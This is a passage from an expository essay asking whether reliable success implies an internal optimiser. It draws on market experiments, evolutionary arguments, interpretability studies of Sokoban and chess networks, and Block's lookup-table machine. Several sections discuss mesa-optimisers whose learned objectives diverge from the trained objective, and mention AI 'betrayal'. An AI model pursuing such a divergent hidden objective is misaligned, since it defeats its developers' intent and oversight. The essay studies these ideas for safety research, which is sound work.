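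Gode and Sunder replaced the people with "zero-intelligence" programs that named random prices. The unconstrained programs could trade at a loss. The constrained ones couldn't, because a buyer bid between zero and its value, and a seller asked between its cost and an upper limit. Neither kind learned anything or tried to get a better price. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average efficiencies in five markets with different values and costs, as percentages of the largest possible gain:

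| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained programs | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Constrained programs | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| People | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency came mostly from the rules of the auction. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that rules matter even more when the traders are software whose objectives may be opaque.

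In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat object that the ban on losses describes the traders, who are rational enough to refuse a bad deal, rather than the rules of the auction. Gode and Sunder called the ban a budget constraint, but a buyer who values wheat at £600 may well arrive with £1,000. An auctioneer can stop her from bidding money she doesn't have, but not from bidding more than £600, because the auctioneer doesn't know what the wheat is worth to her.

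This is right, and it changes what the experiment shows. The first two rows of the table show the effect of changing the traders while keeping the auction the same, and in the fourth market this change roughly doubles the efficiency. But Gjerstad and Shachat go too far when they suggest that the constrained programs seek profit. A program that bids £9.90 for an item it values at £10, when it could have bid £4, avoids a loss but does not seek a profit.

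The market's rules also affect the results. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates Gode and Sunder's results and finds that they depend on cancelling all outstanding bids and asking prices after each trade. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) concludes that explaining double auctions requires understanding both the market's structure and the traders' strategies.

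### Prices and profits

Gode and Sunder also claimed that prices in the constrained markets approached equilibrium, and within a trading day they tended to. High-value buyers and low-cost sellers usually trade early, which leaves less room for prices to vary. In the three-buyer market, the first price can be anywhere from £3 to £10, but once the buyer at £10 and the seller at £3 have traded, the next price must be between £5 and £8. But when a new day began with new items, prices were as scattered as before.

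Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the average price can differ from the equilibrium price if supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose one buyer values an item at £10 and several sellers could each supply it for £5. The equilibrium price is £5, because the sellers would undercut one another. In a simplified version of the random market, the buyer bids at random between £0 and £10, a seller asks at random between £5 and £10, and they trade at the midpoint whenever the bid is at least as high as the ask. The average price is then £7.50. The market is still perfectly efficient, since any sale creates the full gain of £5.

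Cliff and Bruten also designed programs that adjust their profit margins based on which offers other traders accept. These came much closer to human results. Gjerstad and Shachat compared how widely prices varied within a trading period. The typical standard deviation was 8.53 for constrained random programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that used recent trades to estimate how likely each price was to succeed.

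Profits also show differences between traders. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) reports that Gode and Sunder noted individual profits were further from equilibrium values with the constrained programs than with people. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* describes other auctions in which people traded against more sophisticated programs. The total gain was comparable to that in earlier experiments, but the programs made about 20% more profit than the people.

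An efficient result is therefore weak evidence that traders are rational. In the second market, people achieved 99.1% efficiency and random programs 99.2%, so someone who knew only that efficiency was about 99% would have almost no reason to think the traders were people rather than programs, or the reverse. In the fifth market, the random programs did better than the people. To infer what kind of traders they were, the observer would have to look at prices and individual profits, or change something and see what happened.

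Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, studied one such change, a price ceiling set above the equilibrium price. Such a ceiling affects laboratory markets, although in theory it should not, since nobody at equilibrium wants to trade above it. In the example with one buyer, a ceiling of £8 leaves the equilibrium price at £5 but lowers the average random price from £7.50 to £6.50, because it removes the highest bids and asking prices. Gode and Sunder found that a model with random traders accounted for many, though not all, of the differences between the theory and the laboratory results. In this case, a crude model of how the market reaches its prices predicted better than a description of the equilibrium it is heading towards.

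### Firms that survive

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) also tried to explain orderly results without assuming that anyone optimises. He argued that "maximise profit" isn't usable advice under uncertainty, because every action has a range of possible profits, and one action may have both a higher average profit and a greater risk of ruin than another. In his account, the economy selects firms by results. Those that make a profit survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they do, and those that make losses disappear.

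In one of Alchian's examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has the stations can predict where people will still be driving later. If someone moves the stations to another road, the economist can predict the new pattern too, although no traveller has changed roads.

We can also use the argument to predict how an industry will respond to higher wages, even if every owner says that wages don't affect how many people they hire. Suppose each firm sells £1,000 of goods a week. One type employs eight workers and spends £150 on machines, and another employs five workers and spends £420. At a weekly wage of £100, their costs are £950 and £920, so both survive. At £110, the costs are £1,030 and £970, and the first type goes out of business. The average firm now employs fewer workers, just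 as it would if owners had calculated the best response.

This prediction doesn't require the second type to be the best possible. A third design might cost only £900, but the market can't select it if nobody tries it. Alchian emphasised that firms need a positive profit to survive, not the largest possible one. He added that a firm using trial and error can get stuck at a local maximum, like a short-sighted grasshopper on top of one rock in a mound.

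Long survival also does not show that a firm has found a good method. Alchian borrowed the mathematician Émile Borel's example of two million Parisians who pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. Alchian said that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if their heirs took over. The usual formula gives about 80 and 8. In either case, a few players have very long winning records without any skill.

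The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian hadn't explained how successful behaviour lasts or spreads. If owners chose their methods each week by tossing a coin, a method that made a profit one week would be no more likely to be used the next. Alchian did suggest that firms imitate successful rivals, but they may copy the wrong features. Selection is also weak where there is little competition, since a wasteful firm with no rivals can survive for decades.

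### Firms that act as if they maximised

In 1953 Milton Friedman used a similar argument to defend the standard assumption that firms maximise their expected returns. He held that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. He compared firms to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if doing complicated geometry, and to the leaves on a tree, which lie as if each had calculated where it would get the most sunlight. He argued that firms can behave as if they maximised returns without solving any equations, because those that behave very differently tend to go out of business.

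Friedman is right that a theory can predict well without describing the mechanism. His theory that leaves are positioned as if each sought the most sunlight correctly predicts fewer leaves on a tree's south side if a wall shades it. But his imaginary leaves can also move almost instantly, so if someone put up the wall in midsummer, the theory would predict that the leaves rearrange themselves that afternoon. Real leaves would need time to grow or die. Friedman would answer that a theory includes a statement of where it applies. That is reasonable, but without knowing how leaves grow, we can find out where this theory applies only by testing case after case.

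Selection also needn't favour firms that make the market efficient. In a 1990 trading tournament, the winning program waited while others negotiated, then stepped in to trade when a bid and an asking price were close. In later simulations, where profitable programs became more common, this program spread until it made up most of the market. Efficiency then fell because too few traders were left to negotiate. Snashall and Cliff (2019), in *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, ran more than a million simulated sessions and found that an algorithm reputed to be the best often lost to another, depending on the mix of traders. We can't identify the surviving strategy from the claim that the most profitable one survives unless we also know that mix.

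### Falling demand from random shoppers

Gary Becker (1962) asked whether economists needed rational shoppers to explain why people buy less of something when its price rises. He imagined shoppers who spend their whole budget but choose at random among the bundles that cost exactly that much. Suppose each has £10 and apples cost £1. A shopper could buy anything from zero to ten apples and spend the rest on pears, so the average is five. If the price of apples rises to £2, the most anyone can buy is five, and the average falls to 2.5. More generally, with a budget m and a price p, average demand is

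m ÷ 2p

Someone who maximises Ann and Ben's utility function, ln b + ln w, spends half the budget on each good. Becker's random shoppers have the same average demand, so total purchases in a large crowd can't distinguish them from people who maximise that function. Peck (2006) notes in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* that with two goods, the average choices even satisfy a standard condition of revealed preference.

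The website Fresh Economic Thinking quotes Becker's conclusion that the main evidence that households behave "as if" they were rational equally supports the claim that they behave "as if" they were irrational. This is a problem for Friedman's defence because, if both assumptions predict falling demand, successful predictions of it don't support one assumption over the other.

Individual choices can still distinguish random shoppers from rational ones, because someone who spends at random will eventually make contradictory purchases. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six demand experiments that used Becker's random shopper as an alternative to rational choice.

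Sundstrom (2014) points out that falling demand also doesn't show that the goods have gone to the right people. Suppose apples and pears cost £1 each, and one random shopper buys nine apples and one pear while another buys one apple and nine pears. Their combined basket is the same as if each had bought five of each fruit. But if both like variety, as Ann and Ben do, both would gain by swapping four of the first shopper's apples for four of the second's pears.

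According to Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Israel Kirzner objected that Becker hadn't eliminated rationality, because Becker's shoppers take prices as given. This is a good objection if the aim is to explain a whole market. If apples cost £1 and shoppers want more than there are, someone has to notice the shortage and raise the price. Becker's model shows how demand changes after the price rises, but not why the price rises.

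### Where the objective would be

Some people see prices as the way a market computes an optimum. In the three-buyer market, an organiser could announce a price, count the willing buyers and sellers, then raise the price by 60p for each extra buyer or lower it by 60p for each extra seller. At £4, three people want to buy and one wants to sell, so the price rises to £5.20, then £5.80, then £6.40, where two people want to buy and two want to sell. Starting from £9, it falls to £7.80, £7.20 and then £6.60.

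The result also maximises the total gain. When we add up the buyers' and sellers' gains, the single price cancels out, leaving total value minus total cost. Each person has made their own gain as large as possible at that price, so no other set of matching trades could give a larger total.

The organiser doesn't need to know anyone's value or cost, or even that the procedure maximises the total gain. The market is like the square-root program in this way, since the program's update used the slope but not the line that computed the objective. We can reasonably call this computation if the procedure converges, but Scarf's example shows that in some economies it doesn't. Most real markets also have no organiser who delays trade until the price is right.

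Others reply that a market, unlike a program, stores no objective that someone could change. A market is just people trading for their own reasons, so a bad result may come from the way their choices interact rather than from a badly chosen objective. The reply is right that no objective is stored, since the six values and costs belong to six different people and nobody has to add them up.

A government can still change what the market maximises. Suppose making each item causes £4 of damage to neighbours who take no part in the trade. Two trades create £10 for the traders and £8 of damage, a net gain of £2. A single trade, between the buyer at £10 and the seller at £3, would create £7 for the traders and £4 of damage, a net gain of £3. If the government taxes each sale by £4, only that trade is still worthwhile for the traders. They now maximise the total gain minus the damage, although they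 may not know that the neighbours exist.

A tax like this retargets a market that has no central objective, but it acts through the traders' values and costs. If the government knew only that the market had always made two trades at £6.50, it couldn't predict the effect of the tax. The first two buyers might have valued the items at £20 each, in which case the same tax would have stopped neither trade.

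## What does a definition by internal mechanism add?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Under this definition, a market isn't an optimiser if it reaches the largest total gain without anyone in it having written that objective down.

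For example, a satnav estimates how long each of several routes out of town would take and picks the quickest. A signpost may point to the same road because an engineer once made that comparison. Both send drivers the same way, but only the satnav is an optimiser under this definition. The signpost, like the bottle cap, is a product of someone else's optimisation. If a lorry blocks the road, a satnav with traffic reports will choose another route, but the signpost won't change.

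### Why look inside?

Hubinger and colleagues considered neural networks that learn to optimise. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the network scores well on an objective the programmers chose, called the base objective. The training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. It might also produce a network that searches for actions that score high on an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. The programmers don't write the mesa-objective, so it may differ from the base objective.

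In one example, programmers reward a network for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors in training happen to be red. A network that seeks doors and a network that seeks red things earn the same reward during training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, they would go to different places.

An objective inferred from behaviour may not reveal this difference, since any behaviour, including a brick's, fits some objective. Hubinger and colleagues expected the objective used in a search to be more informative, because the network would also use it to compute actions in situations outside training. But they admitted it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

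On the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan objected to Evan Hubinger that training mostly selects for behaviour, so it should be easier to predict how trained networks will behave than what they will contain. Hubinger agreed about training, but replied that behaviour in training doesn't show whether a network searches or gets the same results by rules of thumb. When many networks do equally well, which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, such as a tendency towards simpler networks. One has to know what a searching network looks like inside to judge whether those biases favour search.

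This is a good reason to study mechanisms, but it doesn't show that search is the mechanism to look for. A network that turned towards the nearest red patch, without comparing plans, would also walk past the blue doors. And the programmers could discover the problem by building a maze with blue doors, without looking inside the network. Looking inside helps more if nobody has thought of blue doors, or if the test would be dangerous.

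In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan wanted a definition that would let him tell from a program's source code whether it was optimising, since one purpose of a definition is to avoid the danger of running programs that optimise. He also rejected definitions based on the intentional stance, because someone with the source code doesn't need to take that stance. In a later review of the post, he described agency as "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet developed the kind of definition he wanted.

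### Selection and control

Abram Demski responded to the search definition in *Selection vs Control* by dividing what people call optimisation into two kinds. A selection process can try an option, find out how good it is and try another, and only its final option matters. A control process takes a single path through the world. It may get feedback on the way, but it can't go back, and each action affects which options it has next.

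Natural selection is a selection process, because it tries out many organisms and keeps the kinds that reproduce. A thermostat is a control process, and so is a heat-seeking missile, which has only one flight to hit its target. The missile may have a simple internal model of the target's position, but Demski expects it to steer by a formula instead of comparing possible flight paths, though he isn't sure about real missiles. If he is right, the missile has no objective under the search definition. A chess program combines both processes. It controls the game, since it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by examining many possible continuations.

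The two kinds also differ in how easily we can measure them. If a chess program compares 32 moves and picks the one it scores highest, it achieves 5 bits of optimisation by Yudkowsky's measure, and a programmer can list the 31 moves it rejected. But if the program overvalues its queen, the move it scores highest may lose the game. To measure how well it controls the game, we would again need a default distribution.

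Demski considered several ways to make the distinction exact and found a problem with each:

- Selection might require perfect feedback. But many search algorithms have only imperfect feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer still doesn't search.
- Selection might require that earlier choices leave later options unchanged. But a gambler choosing between slot machines has the same options every time, and still has to live with the result of every pull.
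- Selection might be a process in which only the final result counts. But natural selection never stops to deliver a final result.

He suggested that selection and control might be two ways to analyse a system instead of two kinds of system, and said he was still somewhat confused about the issue. For explanation, it may be enough to ask the narrower question of whether the options exist inside the system before it acts. If they do, someone might be able to find and change them.

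### Plans in a Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. They trained the network by trial and error on 8-by-8 grids with four boxes. It has no built-in model of how moves change the board, but networks of this design solve more levels if they have to wait a few steps before moving. This suggests that they plan, though elaborate rules of thumb might have the same effect.

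They set three conditions for planning. The network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

To look for plans, they asked in which direction the next box to leave each square would go, and from which direction the player would next enter the square. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up to get a score for each of the five answers. The team trained probes on 3,000 attempts at levels and tested them on another 1,000.

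The probes predicted the network's later moves much better than similar probes that were given only the board. Since each probe had just 160 weights, the probes are unlikely to have computed the moves themselves. Across the whole grid, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the team made the network wait for five steps, these routes predicted its later behaviour more accurately.

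But a probe can find information that a network never uses, so the team also changed the numbers. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the network normally took the short one. If g is the list of 32 numbers at a square and w is the probe's list of weights for one answer, they replaced g with

g′ = g + w

They used the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with weights from untrained, random probes. The average success rates were:

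| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes often worked too, and their results varied widely between probes, so almost any disturbance may sometimes divert the network from the short route. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where trained probes succeeded about twenty times as often as random ones. The team also made the 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 originals, so the levels were less varied than their number suggests.

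Suppose two networks each solve 95% of levels, one by planning and the other by reacting to each position as it comes. Their solve rates don't distinguish them, or show which route either network took through a level. With the planning network, an observer can read from its internal values which way it will push a box many moves later, and can make it push the box another way by changing those values at a few squares. This meets Woodward's requirement that an explanation show how the result would have been different.

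The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network seems to start with an obvious route, find it blocked and switch to a longer one, but they describe this evidence as qualitative. They also found that the network began to benefit from extra time at about the stage in training when its plans became readable. It is still not known whether networks in general learn to plan.

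### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design, trained on 10-by-10 boards, and found that they could read its plans without probes. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. In 59 of the 96 channels, the numbers record parts of planned paths. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 of the 59, chosen at random, still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

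They also found that some of the network's connections extend a path forwards from a box, one square at a time, while others extend it backwards from a target. A wall produces negative numbers that spread back along the path and erase it, so a different route can form. When two routes for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Knowing the mechanism let the team do things they couldn't have done with only a record of solved levels. They made the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong, which enabled the network to solve a 40-by-40 level, sixteen times the area of any board it had trained on.

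Studying the mechanism also shows that the network doesn't score routes by length, although an observer might infer that it does because it usually takes short routes and lost 0.1 points for each step in training. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't record length. The network usually chooses short routes because their two ends meet sooner. The team used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

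They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, with a planning process and a learned way of valuing moves. This is reasonable, though the network fits the search definition only loosely. It compares routes and keeps the one with the higher numbers, but its preference for short routes isn't part of any score. That preference comes from how quickly paths grow, so even a complete description of the stored values would leave out part of what the network appears to pursue.

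Both Sokoban networks had trained on a task that requires planning. According to *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Lindsey and colleagues were the first to locate a planning mechanism inside a language model, in 2025. The paper reports replicating their finding in openly available models. It also reports that a family of methods that can change a model's recall of facts failed completely to change its plans. A failed intervention may therefore mean that researchers used the wrong method, rather than that the model has no plan.

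### The move the network didn't play

Even if a network contains a search, that search may not determine what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. In normal use, a separate program searches through possible continuations with the network's help, but the network can also play on its own. Earlier research found that the network itself looks ahead by representing moves it might play later.

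The network processes a position in 15 layers, and the team calculated which move it would have chosen after each layer. In some puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move after a middle layer but chose a different move after the final one. The team collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". In 97% of them, another part of the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the chosen move. Look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, since probes could identify the player's next move in the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved.

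Most of the forgotten solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually chose a quieter move. The team suspected that its later layers favoured safety. When they altered the activity of a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had previously solved.

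Someone who knew only about the look-ahead would have wrongly predicted that the network would play the winning move, while someone who knew only its record might have concluded that it couldn't find such moves. Predicting its move in a given position requires knowing how strongly its caution competes with its look-ahead there.

### Finding the best price without a search

Some systems find optima without searching for them. Suppose a firm makes an item for £20 and can sell 100 − p of them at a price of p pounds. Its profit is

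(p − 20)(100 − p)

A first program tries every whole price from £0 to £100 and keeps the most profitable, £60. A second uses algebra to find the price at which the slope of the profit function, 120 − 2p, is zero, which is also £60. A third is a network that has learned to charge £50 plus half the cost of making the item, based on the firm's past decisions, and it gets £60 too.

If the cost rises to £30, all three programs charge £65. But suppose the cost stays at £20 and demand increases, so that the firm can sell 140 − p items. If someone enters the new demand, the first two programs will charge £80, while the third cannot use this information and will still charge £60. Now suppose demand stays at its original level but the government bans prices from £58 to £62. The first program can skip these prices and choose £57 or £63, which are equally profitable, but the algebra still gives £60.

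Knowing the mechanism therefore lets us predict which changes each program can cope with, even though their results were identical at first. But the search definition groups the algebra program with the learned rule, even though the algebra program behaves like the search when demand changes. Whether someone can give a system a new objective may depend more on whether the system takes an objective as an input than on whether it compares options.

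A post recommending Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" calls the search direct optimisation and the learned rule amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser works out the best response when it needs it, while an amortised optimiser applies a function it learned earlier. Direct optimisation takes more computation at the time but needs little data. Amortised optimisation is quick but needs many examples, and how well it handles unfamiliar situations depends on them. The post treats the two as ends of a spectrum and people as a mixture of both. An experienced chess player, for instance, may recognise a good move at once and then calculate to check it.

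The post lists model-free reinforcement learning, the method that produced the Sokoban networks, as an example of amortised optimisation. Yet those networks build and compare routes while they play. Leela's network learned to imitate the results of a search, but it also does some look-ahead itself. A network's training method therefore doesn't show which kind of optimisation it performs, and the network may do both.

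People are also a difficult case for the search definition. Hubinger and colleagues count humans as optimisers and refer to an objective function stored in the brain. But someone may compare six flats without having a fixed way to score them, and after seeing a balcony she may decide that she cares less about the rent. She is searching, but her preferences may form during the search instead of being stored beforehand. If we say that whatever in her brain settles the choice represents her objective, we could say the same of the learned rule for setting prices.

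Natural selection has the opposite problem from the algebra program, because it tries options but represents no objective. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example of a base optimiser, though they call this only an "evocative analogy". Strictly read, their definition excludes natural selection, because nothing stores a measure of fitness separately from the organisms and their surroundings. Whether the objective is stored separately matters to anyone who wants to change the result. A programmer can edit a network's training objective in one line, while a wheat breeder has to change which plants reproduce. But no longer calling natural selection an optimiser wouldn't change any prediction about the sex ratios of fig wasps.

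The definition also leaves out some systems that could be dangerous. Demski points out that a control process might be powerful and badly misdirected without any internal search. He thinks such a process wouldn't explicitly plan a betrayal, so it makes sense to look for search if betrayal is the worry. But a missile that follows a formula can be as dangerous to a plane's passengers as one that compares flight paths.

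### What makes something a search?

A mechanistic definition is meant to identify an optimiser without relying on its results. But it may still rely on the results of the optimiser's parts, because "search" and "represent" describe what those parts do, not what they are made of.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behaviourally faithful explanations, which give the same outputs as the network, from explanatorily faithful ones, whose intermediate steps also match the network's. Explaining the first pricing program as setting a slope to zero would give the right price, £60, but the wrong steps. To identify a search, researchers therefore need an explanation whose steps match the network's.

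They also need a way to tell what the steps represent. One criterion that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt is that a pattern of activity must carry information about the thing it represents, but this isn't enough on its own. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes had given weight to some channels that only correlated with the plan. Redirecting the player with those probes worked 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for the channels the team had identified directly. The team therefore relied partly on a channel's effects to decide what it represented.

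A part's effects on other parts are different from the success of the whole, so a definition by internal mechanism isn't circular. The chess network represented winning moves that it didn't play, which would be impossible if representing a move meant playing it.

There is still a danger of describing too many systems as searches. A thermostat could be said to consider switching the heating on or leaving it off and pick whichever suits the temperature, although nothing inside it corresponds to the option it rejects. In the Sokoban network, the rejected route exists for a while as numbers on the squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections through which two competing routes suppress each other, both routes stayed active. If researchers can find a rejected option and keep it active in this way, they have evidence of a search whether or not the system found the best answer.

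The Sokoban research only partly fulfils Filan's hope of recognising an optimiser without running it. The researchers first ran the network and compared its channels' activity with where the boxes went to learn what the channels stood for. They could then read from the weights how the network extends a path.

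## Can reliable success show what is inside a system?

Researchers had to read and change the numbers inside the Sokoban networks to show that the networks planned, because success alone doesn't prove that a system contains a certain mechanism. Disturbing a system can reveal more than its past results do. For example, the program that replayed stored steps towards the square root of two went wrong as soon as someone altered its guess. But a stored list can also pass this kind of test if it includes a response to every possible disturbance.

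### A list of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every conversation people could type in an hour where one side's replies are all sensible. Programmers list these conversations in advance, perhaps writing the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge answers, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

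Block argued against the view that intelligence, meaning the ability to think at all, is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. This view already covers more than the observed results, because it includes responses to questions that nobody asks. The machine has this capacity for an hour, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

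One objection is that any machine would then owe its intelligence to its programmers. Block replied that if programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the thinking it did with them would be its own. He also didn't require an intelligent system to work the way people do. If Martians talked and traded with us as other people do, he would call them intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. His argument requires only that one kind of process doesn't count as intelligent.

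Block compared the machine to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Both games look brilliant, but if one grandmaster left, Jones would have to find his own moves, which would expose him. Nothing a judge types during the hour would expose Block's machine.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The judge could reveal a difference in behaviour by continuing to type after the hour is up. Block replies that a longer list would pass a longer test. He is right that some list would be enough for a test of any given length, but any given list would run out if the test continued long enough.

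### Ten keys, twenty times

Such lists grow quickly even for a simpler machine. Suppose someone presses one of ten digit keys at each step, and the machine must reply with the last digit of the total so far. If the person presses 7, 5 and 9, the correct replies are 7, 2 and 1. A table of stored replies needs 10 entries for the first step, 100 for the second and 10²⁰ for the twentieth. At a billion entries a second, filling in the twentieth step would take more than 3,000 years.

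A program can do the same job by adding each new digit to its last output and dropping any tens digit. It needs to store only one digit, and it still works at the twenty-first step, where the table has no entries.

Block's machine would be far larger. A typist who produces 60 words a minute from a vocabulary of 10,000 could type 10^14,400 different sequences in an hour. Most of them are nonsense, but the machine needs a sensible reply even to a judge who types nonsense.

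Block claimed only that such a machine is possible in principle, so these numbers don't refute him, but they do help us infer how real machines work. Suppose a pocket calculator gives correct replies to 1,000 sequences of twenty digits, chosen at random after it left the factory. If it could handle only 99% of sequences, its chance of getting all 1,000 right would be about one in 23,000. It therefore almost certainly handles more than 99% of the 10²⁰ possible sequences. Its memory is far too small to store that many replies, so it must use some shorter method.

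This inference works only if the sequences are random. If the manufacturer had known them beforehand, 20,000 stored replies would have been enough. The inference also rules out only the table of stored replies. The calculator might still keep a single digit, keep the whole total, or turn a small wheel with ten teeth.

### The agent structure problem

Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The idea that it probably does is a "pre-formal conjecture", according to the web page *Agent structure problem*. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair describes how one might turn the conjecture into a theorem.

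His working definition of an agent has three parts. A world model starts with little information and improves with observations. A planning module proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes. A representation of values determines which outcome the agent prefers. This resembles the search definition of an optimiser, with a world model added.

Altair imagines running many policies in many environments, scoring each policy on its overall performance, and discarding any that score too low or take too long to describe. The limit on description length removes the lookup tables. It resembles the description-length test for inferred goals, but applies to the system itself instead of an observer's account of it. The limit can't be too strict, because a very short program can't do much, so Altair would always set it high enough to allow at least one true agent.

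He hopes that the remaining policies would have to become more agent-like as the runs get longer, the required score rises and the policies' permitted length shrinks. Ideally, someone could then calculate the least agent structure a trained network must have from its size, running time and performance.

But short programs can also succeed without being agents. In Altair's example, a policy that follows the left-hand wall always gets out of mazes without loops. It has no map and doesn't compare routes. The algebra program that set the best price was also short, and it succeeded without searching.

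We could try to exclude wall-following by adding mazes with loops, where it may circle the same block forever. But if the score depends only on whether a policy ever gets out, a policy that moves at random will also succeed, because in a finite maze it eventually reaches the exit with probability 1. From the closed end of a 100-step corridor, it would take 10,000 steps on average to reach the other end, so it would almost always fail if limited to 1,000 steps.

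Each new condition rules out a shortcut, but a theorem would have to rule out every shortcut, including those nobody has thought of. Altair doesn't yet call his proposal a conjecture, because he hasn't defined "structure" or most of the other terms precisely enough for anyone to prove or refute it.

### Every good regulator

An older theorem seems to show that successful systems must contain at least one of Altair's parts, the world model. Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) claims that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. Many have taken this to mean that controlling something well requires an internal model of it.

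The theorem establishes something much weaker. In the theorem, a successful regulator minimises the entropy of the outcome, making it as predictable as possible. Suppose the temperature outside a house is 0, 10 or 20 degrees, with equal probability, and a heater can add 0, 10 or 20 degrees. With the heater off, the entropy of the indoor temperature is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the heater adds 20 degrees on cold days, 10 on mild days and nothing on warm days, the house is always at 20 degrees and the entropy is zero.

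Suppose the heater has two switches that each add 10 degrees. On mild days, a regulator could choose between them at random and the house would be just as warm, but always using the same switch is simpler. The simplest successful regulator therefore does the same thing whenever the outside temperature is the same. The theorem's "model" is this rule, which assigns one action to each state.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that such a rule could assign the same action to every state. In a cave that stays at 12 degrees all year, for example, the simplest successful regulator is a heater that stays off, and it would count as a model of the cave. Even the rule for the house only matches a setting to the present weather, and doesn't predict tomorrow's temperature or what would happen if someone opened a window. Low entropy isn't necessarily desirable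 either, since a house always at 40 degrees scores as well as one always at 20.

According to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the 1970 paper on the theorem has more than 1,700 citations, although it makes misleading claims and doesn't state clearly what it shows. A commenter on *Fixing the good regulator theorem* reports that John C. Baez also doubts that the paper proves what it claims to. The commenter suspects that the confident title and many citations led many people to assume that someone else had checked.

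### Betting on a lever

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger theorem about models that make predictions. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that each action, taken in each state, will lead to each possible next state. Anyone with these probabilities could simulate the environment.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and always takes the same action given the same goal and history.

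The agent must also be able to take instructions. A simple goal might be to reach a certain state eventually, or at the next step. A sequence of n such goals has depth n, and a composite goal lets the agent choose between sequences. The agent is competent up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If δ is 0.2, for example, its chance of success is at least 80% of a perfect agent's. The theorem holds regardless of the agent's inner workings or training.

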